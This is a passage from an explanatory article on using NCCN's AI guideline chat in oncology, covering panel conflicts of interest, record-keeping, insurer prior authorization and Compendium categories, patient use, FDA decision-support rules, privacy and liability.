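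NCCN seems to have enforced the limits more strictly after the 2016 study drew attention to the problem. In 2014 and 2015, more than 80% of those who appeared to exceed a limit stayed on the panel throughout the following year. From 2017 to 2020, only 46.6% did, compared with 89.4% of those within the limits. NCCN appears to have been less strict with newcomers. Of those who joined panels between 2017 and 2021, 5.5% had apparently exceeded a limit in the year before they joined.

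NCCN disputes some of these counts. In its 2016 reply, it said that fewer than 1% of members across all its panels exceeded the limits in 2014, after correcting errors in the database and removing exempt payments. For the same year, the critics counted eight physicians, or 6%, on the four panels they studied, according to UNC Lineberger's *Study finds links*. Saririan and colleagues add that NCCN has since attributed about half of the apparent violations to incorrect or misleading database entries. If NCCN is right, the half who stayed on their panels may have broken no rule. NCCN hasn't published the review behind that estimate, so outsiders can't confirm it.

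None of these counts shows that a payment changed a recommendation. A reader with doubts about a particular drug can look up the panel members' disclosures, but NCCN publishes only vote totals, so the reader can't tell how a member with ties to a competing company voted.

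## Using answers in patient care: records, insurance and law

A doctor who has checked an answer may want to mention it in the patient's record, print it for the patient or use it in a request to an insurer. NCCN encourages some of this, saying that Plus AI subscribers can share printouts with patients, caregivers and insurers. But the guideline page is more useful than the chat's text for the record and the insurer.

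### The note in the record

A good note lets another doctor find the recommendation and understand why it applied to this patient. Take the woman with stage III colon cancer in the earlier example, and suppose the laboratory found that her tumor was MMR-deficient. Her oncologist could write:

> Colon adenocarcinoma after complete removal, stage IIIB (pT3 pN1b M0), MMR-deficient, ECOG 0. I reviewed the options in the NCCN colon cancer guideline, version [number], page [code], on [date]. We discussed FOLFOX with and without atezolizumab, including the higher rate of severe side effects with atezolizumab. She chose FOLFOX with atezolizumab. I used NCCN's AI chat to find the page and followed the flowchart myself.

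The version and date matter because the guideline may change within weeks, and someone may read the note years later. The note doesn't include the chat's text because doctors often copy from earlier notes, and a mistake in a pasted answer could stay in the record long after anyone remembers where it came from. If the hospital wants to keep the answer, it can save a dated copy separately, since the same question may get a different answer next time.

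NCCN's license is another reason not to paste answers. The early 2025 version forbids users to present content they have modified as based on NCCN's content. A doctor who shortens an answer and labels it "per NCCN" could breach that clause, but a note in the doctor's own words that cites the guideline probably wouldn't.

### Prior authorization and the Compendium

Prior authorization is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. The doctor's office sends the diagnosis, the planned treatment and the reasons for it, and the insurer compares them with its policy. According to *Step Edits Unlocked* (2026), a handout from the oncology association NCODA, Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide Medicare benefits, made 52.8 million of these decisions in 2024, up from 49.8 million in 2023. The plans fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024,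 or about 8%. The figures cover all kinds of care, not just cancer.

Many insurers use the NCCN Drugs and Biologics Compendium to decide whether to cover a cancer drug. It lists the cancers each drug suits, with a category of evidence for each use, and NCCN takes the entries directly from its guidelines. The Compendium matters most for off-label uses, which are common in oncology because drug companies don't seek approval for every cancer a drug may help.

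CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, covers an off-label drug in a cancer regimen if the use is "medically accepted," according to its *Technical Revision Only to the Medicare Benefit Policy (MBP) Manual* (2024). Contractors decide this mainly from five drug compendia, including NCCN's. Noridian's *Determination of Approved and Accepted Off-label Drug Indications* describes how one contractor decides when no more specific Medicare rule applies. An unfavorable listing in any of the five compendia rules out payment, even if another supports the use. If a compendium doesn't mention the use, Noridian counts that neither for nor against it.

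Insurers agree about the top and bottom categories but differ on 2B:

| Payer | Category 1 or 2A | Category 2B | Category 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noridian (Medicare Parts A and B, off-label uses) | Accepted | Doctor must supply phase II or III studies | Not accepted |
| AmeriHealth Caritas VIP Care (off-label uses) | Accepted | Not enough by itself | Not enough by itself |
| UnitedHealthcare (commercial plans, injectable drugs) | Medically necessary | Medically necessary | Unproven |
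| Cigna | Accepted | Accepted | Not covered unless the FDA has approved the use |

The last three rows come from AmeriHealth Caritas VIP Care's off-label policy, UnitedHealthcare's *Oncology Medication Clinical Coverage* (2026) and Cigna's *Drug and Biologic Coverage Policy*. A chat answer that changes 2A to 2B would therefore not affect a Cigna patient's coverage, but it could greatly affect a Medicare patient's.

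A good category doesn't guarantee payment. Elranatamab, the multiple myeloma drug mentioned earlier, is category 2A, but UnitedHealthcare prefers a similar drug, teclistamab. Patients new to treatment must use teclistamab unless they can't tolerate it or have a medical reason to avoid it, in which case their doctor must also attest that elranatamab isn't likely to cause the same problem. "Preferred" means something different here than in an NCCN guideline, so citing NCCN's "preferred" label in a request won't satisfy an insurer that prefers another product.

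Insurers also set conditions that no guideline covers. Since August 2026, UnitedHealthcare has also reviewed where patients will receive some cancer drugs, under its *Certain oncology medications added to Site of Care Policy* (2026). For Minnesota's public programs, the State of Minnesota's *Oncology Drugs* (2025) requires the prescriber to be a specialist in the patient's disease or to have consulted one, so a family doctor can't meet the requirement by consulting an AI chat instead.

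A use that fails the category test may still be covered. Some states require insurers to cover certain off-label uses or to accept other compendia, and these laws override UnitedHealthcare's policy. The company also covers all chemotherapy drugs for cancer patients under 19. After a denial, the patient's plan and state law are worth checking.

### How two small errors could sink a request

Mogamulizumab (Poteligeo) is an antibody for certain blood cancers. Its US label doesn't include adult T-cell leukemia/lymphoma, a rare and aggressive disease. One insurer's *Provider Notification of Retail Drug Policy Criteria Change* (2026), citing NCCN, added coverage for that disease from June 2026, but only when the drug is given with the chemotherapy regimen CHOP.

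Suppose a doctor asks a chat about a patient with this disease, and it replies that mogamulizumab is an NCCN option, category 2A. Suppose also that the guideline lists the drug only with CHOP and as category 2B. (The exchange and the 2B are invented for this example.) The answer has the right drug and disease, but it leaves out CHOP and gives the wrong category.

The doctor's assistant uses the answer to fill in the request and asks for mogamulizumab alone. An insurer with the June 2026 rule could deny it because CHOP is missing. Under AmeriHealth Caritas VIP Care's rule, adding CHOP wouldn't be enough, because category 2B doesn't qualify without published research, and the assistant, believing the category was 2A, would have attached none. The office can correct the request or appeal, but someone with an aggressive cancer may not have time to wait.

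The opposite mistake also does harm. If the guideline rated a drug category 2A and the chat reported 2B, the doctor might spend an evening looking for trial evidence the insurer didn't need, or choose another drug to avoid a denial that wouldn't have happened.

Attaching the chat's answer wouldn't have helped, because the insurer's rule refers to NCCN's recommendation, and the chat only describes that recommendation in text no panel has approved. The reviewer may also have the original recommendation, since NCCN's 2024 list of licensees includes eviCore and New Century Health, which manage cancer benefits for insurers. A reviewer who finds that the answer differs from the Compendium will go by the Compendium and may then doubt the rest of the request.

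The office should attach as evidence the guideline page or Compendium entry that contains the recommendation, with its version, category and conditions. The PDF page is probably better than a screenshot of the Navigator, which could easily miss the footnotes because they open in a separate window. The office should mark the patient's path on the page and include the test result or scan report that proves the patient meets each condition. A Plus AI printout can serve as a cover sheet, but only after someone has compared it with the page.

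The early 2025 license bans copying and distributing content, which complicates sending guideline pages to a reviewer. NCCN encourages sharing Plus AI printouts, but that doesn't clearly extend to the pages themselves. An office that sends them routinely should ask NCCN for permission. Otherwise it can cite the guideline, version and page code, which should be enough for a reviewer with access to the original.

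### Patients and caregivers as users

Patients can use the chat's free sessions, but the guidelines it uses are written for professionals. A patient who reads "category 2B" may think it rates their own chances, but it describes the evidence and the panel's vote. A list of five drug combinations can also alarm a patient if nobody explains that three are for tumors with a different mutation.

The NCCN Guidelines for Patients contain the same recommendations in plainer language. Health communication specialists write them for lower reading levels and include pictures, a glossary and lists of questions to ask the doctor. Panel members check the medical content, patient advocates comment on the drafts, and NCCN revises the text using reader surveys and focus groups. According to NCCN's *Free Patient Resources*, the patient guidelines are free, some are translated, and patients can order print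 copies when available.

This expert review is the biggest advantage of the patient versions, because nobody reads a chat answer before it appears. But a booklet can't respond to a patient's particular test results, and it may lag behind changes to the professional guideline. A patient could start with the booklet, then ask the chat which test results affect the choice of treatment, and take the answer to the next appointment as a list of questions.

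A doctor who gives a patient a printout should first cross out the options that don't apply and write down why. Adding the name of the matching patient guideline also helps, because the printout will probably use terms the patient has never seen.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says more than 300 million people ask it health questions every week, Flinn reports. In a March 2026 poll by KFF, a health policy organization, about one in three US adults said they had used AI for health information in the past year. One in five of these users said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a provider. People in this group are probably at the greatest risk from a wrong answer, since they may have no doctor to check it with.

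Peter Yang, a former technology product manager, turned to AI when doctors found a new mass in his mother's chest after three earlier bouts of breast cancer. It helped him most with finding out which referrals she needed and whom to call, though he had expected it to be most useful for researching the disease. Mistakes in these tasks are usually easier to notice and correct than mistakes about drugs. For example, if a caller reaches the wrong department, hospital staff will say so.

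Other patients use AI for second opinions. Joel Granoff, a health care consultant, had rising PSA levels and a suspicious lesion on an MRI scan, but his first biopsy didn't confirm cancer and his doctor suggested waiting. He gave ChatGPT his records, including a chart of where the doctors had taken tissue, and it replied that they had missed the suspicious area. Granoff does have prostate cancer. His story shows that a general chatbot can raise a question worth taking to a doctor, but articles are less likely to feature patients whom a chatbot frightened needlessly. NCCN's chat would have been less suited to Granoff's question, because answering it depended more on interpreting his scans and biopsy chart than on looking up a recommendation.

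Some patients use free software built by other patients and caregivers. OncoTeam, for example, explains lab results, tracks blood counts and tumor markers, searches for clinical trials and drafts updates for relatives. These tools lack FDA clearance, and their developers generally present them as a way to prepare for a conversation with the care team.

### When decision software counts as a medical device

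The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four criteria. The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The latest version, dated 29 January, replaced one issued on 6 January.

Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) write in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA issued the 6 January version without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for such substantial changes. The guidance describes the agency's current thinking and isn't binding. It mentions AI only as one example of a method software might use, so applying it to an AI chat takes some interpretation.

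The table applies the criteria to a guideline chat like NCCN's. The third row's statement that software advising patients is a device comes from the FDA. The rest is analysis, and the FDA may disagree with it.

| Criterion | When a clinician asks | When a patient asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The software doesn't analyze medical images, signals or patterns | Met if the chat takes only written questions and ordinary test results | Same |
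| 2. It displays or analyzes medical information | Met; the law names clinical practice guidelines as an example | Same |
| 3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional | Probably met if the answer presents options | Not met; the FDA says software that advises patients or caregivers is a device |
| 4. The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation | Depends on the links, the stated limits and what the user learns about the system | Not met, because no professional is reviewing it |

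The first criterion is easy to meet as long as users type in results and not raw data. In one FDA example of software it does not regulate, a doctor enters the result of an approved EGFR mutation test for lung cancer and the software lists the approved drugs. In a similar example, software reads a file of the patient's genetic variants and recommends drugs. The FDA considers that software a device because the agency treats genetic sequences as a pattern. A guideline chat that began accepting such files, or scans, would probably fail this criterion.

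For the third criterion, the FDA accepts a list of options, even a ranked one, but not a specific instruction to treat. If only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives just that one, provided the software meets the other criteria. An answer that leaves out valid alternatives, as the invented melanoma answer did, is therefore a regulatory concern as well as a medical one. One such answer wouldn't make the chat a device, since the test depends on what the maker intends, but a product designed to recommend only one of several valid options would be harder to defend as a non-device.

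The fourth criterion is the hardest to judge from outside. The FDA's example of a tool that meets it lists treatments for kidney failure from practice guidelines, identifies those guidelines, describes how the patient's facts match their criteria, and points out missing information. The FDA also recommends a plain description of how the developer built and tested the software, with the results, though developers can make review possible in other ways. NCCN's links help it meet this criterion, but the lack of a published accuracy test and of the model's name counts against it, unless NCCN gives users this information elsewhere.

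The FDA also considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the doctor probably won't have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Most guideline questions can wait an hour, but a maker that promoted its chat for emergencies, such as a tumor pressing on the spinal cord, would have a weaker claim to the exception.

The criterion also requires only that a doctor be able to review the basis for an answer, which is much easier to establish than whether the review will catch a mistake. Software could satisfy the law and still mislead doctors who read its sources, as happened in the skin disease study.

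The chat may not need FDA approval for use by patients, even if it counts as a device. The FDA applies its other digital health policies to software for patients, and under some of them it chooses not to enforce the device rules. NCCN could also argue that it wrote the guidelines for professionals and that patients just have access to them. That argument is weaker for a chat than for a PDF, because the chat writes a new answer to the patient's own question and NCCN gives patients free sessions. It would help users if NCCN explained how it sees the chat's legal status for professionals and for patients.

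ASCO has been more explicit about its own tool, Guidelines Assistant. Its chief executive, Hudis, told The ASCO Post that the assistant isn't meant to be a clinical support tool. In the same interview, he described a busy clinician using it for a narrow question about a particular treatment and cancer. These statements are consistent if the assistant is meant only to find text, leaving the doctor to apply it. A maker's stated purpose matters legally, but the FDA's examples of decision support include reference information and guideline matching, so the agency could still classify the assistant as decision support.

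The rules could change. On 18 August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the kind that writes text, and asked for comments on how to assess their risk, test them before release and monitor them afterwards. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes a proposed framework that rates risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. A guideline chat would rate low on independence, because a doctor makes the decision, but fairly high on the seriousness of a wrong output. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports this approach but wants the FDA to make clear that the framework doesn't apply to software outside the legal definition of a device.

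RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. The paper isn't a rule, and none of this applies outside the United States.

### Privacy of what users type

Detailed questions get better answers but give NCCN more information about the patient. NCCN's *Privacy Policy* from September 2025, before the chat existed, doesn't mention chat text or patients' health details. Users give NCCN and others who help run the site the right to store and use any information they submit, and NCCN accepts no liability for that information. NCCN logs users' activity and internet addresses, and it may disclose personal information in response to a court order. It says it encrypts sensitive information and limits which employees can see personal data. The policy may have changed since, so the current version is worth checking.

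The chat's history feature raises the questions of how long NCCN keeps past conversations and whether deleting one removes it from NCCN's systems, which the old policy couldn't have covered. NCCN also hasn't named the model, so users can't tell who runs it or whether an outside company receives their questions.

The main federal law for US clinicians is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It generally requires a hospital or practice to have a contract, called a business associate agreement, with any company that handles identifiable patient information on its behalf. A doctor's personal NCCN account is unlikely to come with one, so the doctor should leave out names, birth dates, record numbers and exact treatment dates. The doctor can use the guideline without these details, and "surgery four weeks ago" is as useful as the date. A rare cancer combined with a small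 town can also identify someone, so the doctor should leave out the town too.

HIPAA generally doesn't protect what patients type into a website, unless the site is acting for their doctor or insurer. Patients can describe the tumor without identifying themselves. Uploading whole records, as Granoff did with ChatGPT, gives a company far more information than most questions require.

### Who answers for a harmful decision

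NCCN's early 2025 license puts nearly all the responsibility on the user. NCCN describes the content as educational, "not medical advice," and makes no claim that it applies to any specific patient. Clinicians may use it to support treatment but must apply their own professional judgment. NCCN doesn't promise that the content is accurate or current, and it excludes liability for any damages, including loss of life, as far as the law allows.

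Such terms are common for medical references, and they make some sense for a flowchart, because NCCN can't know which patient a reader has in mind. They are harder to justify for a chat, where a user can describe one patient in detail and get an answer that appears to be about that patient, and where the software may cause harm by choosing the wrong branch. NCCN may have written new terms for the chat, so a hospital should read the chat's terms before letting its staff use it.

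In a US malpractice case, the main question is usually whether the doctor acted as a reasonably careful doctor would have. Relying on a wrong answer from the chat is a poor defense when the answer linked to the page that would have corrected it. A note showing that the doctor followed the flowchart is better evidence of care. The hospital may also be liable, for example as the doctor's employer.

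It is much less certain that a patient could successfully sue NCCN. The license is a contract with the user, so a patient who never opened an account didn't agree to it. But the patient would still need a legal basis for the claim and would have to prove that the chat caused the harm, even though a doctor made the treatment decision. A patient who used the chat alone would face the disclaimers directly and have no doctor to share the blame.

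Doctors have reason to object to this arrangement. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. This argument is strong for errors a doctor can't see, such as more frequent guessing after a change of model, but weaker when the chat omits a condition printed on the linked page.

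Even if the FDA agreed, the change might not apply to a guideline chat for clinicians, because the groups' request concerns medical devices and a chat that meets the four criteria isn't one. The fourth criterion assumes that the doctor reviews the basis for each recommendation and doesn't rely primarily on the software. If something goes wrong, a maker that uses the exception to avoid device regulation can cite the same assumption to argue that the doctor was responsible. Before buying Plus AI for its staff, a hospital should therefore try to negotiate who pays if the chat misstates the guideline, and ask for notice whenever NCCN changes the model.
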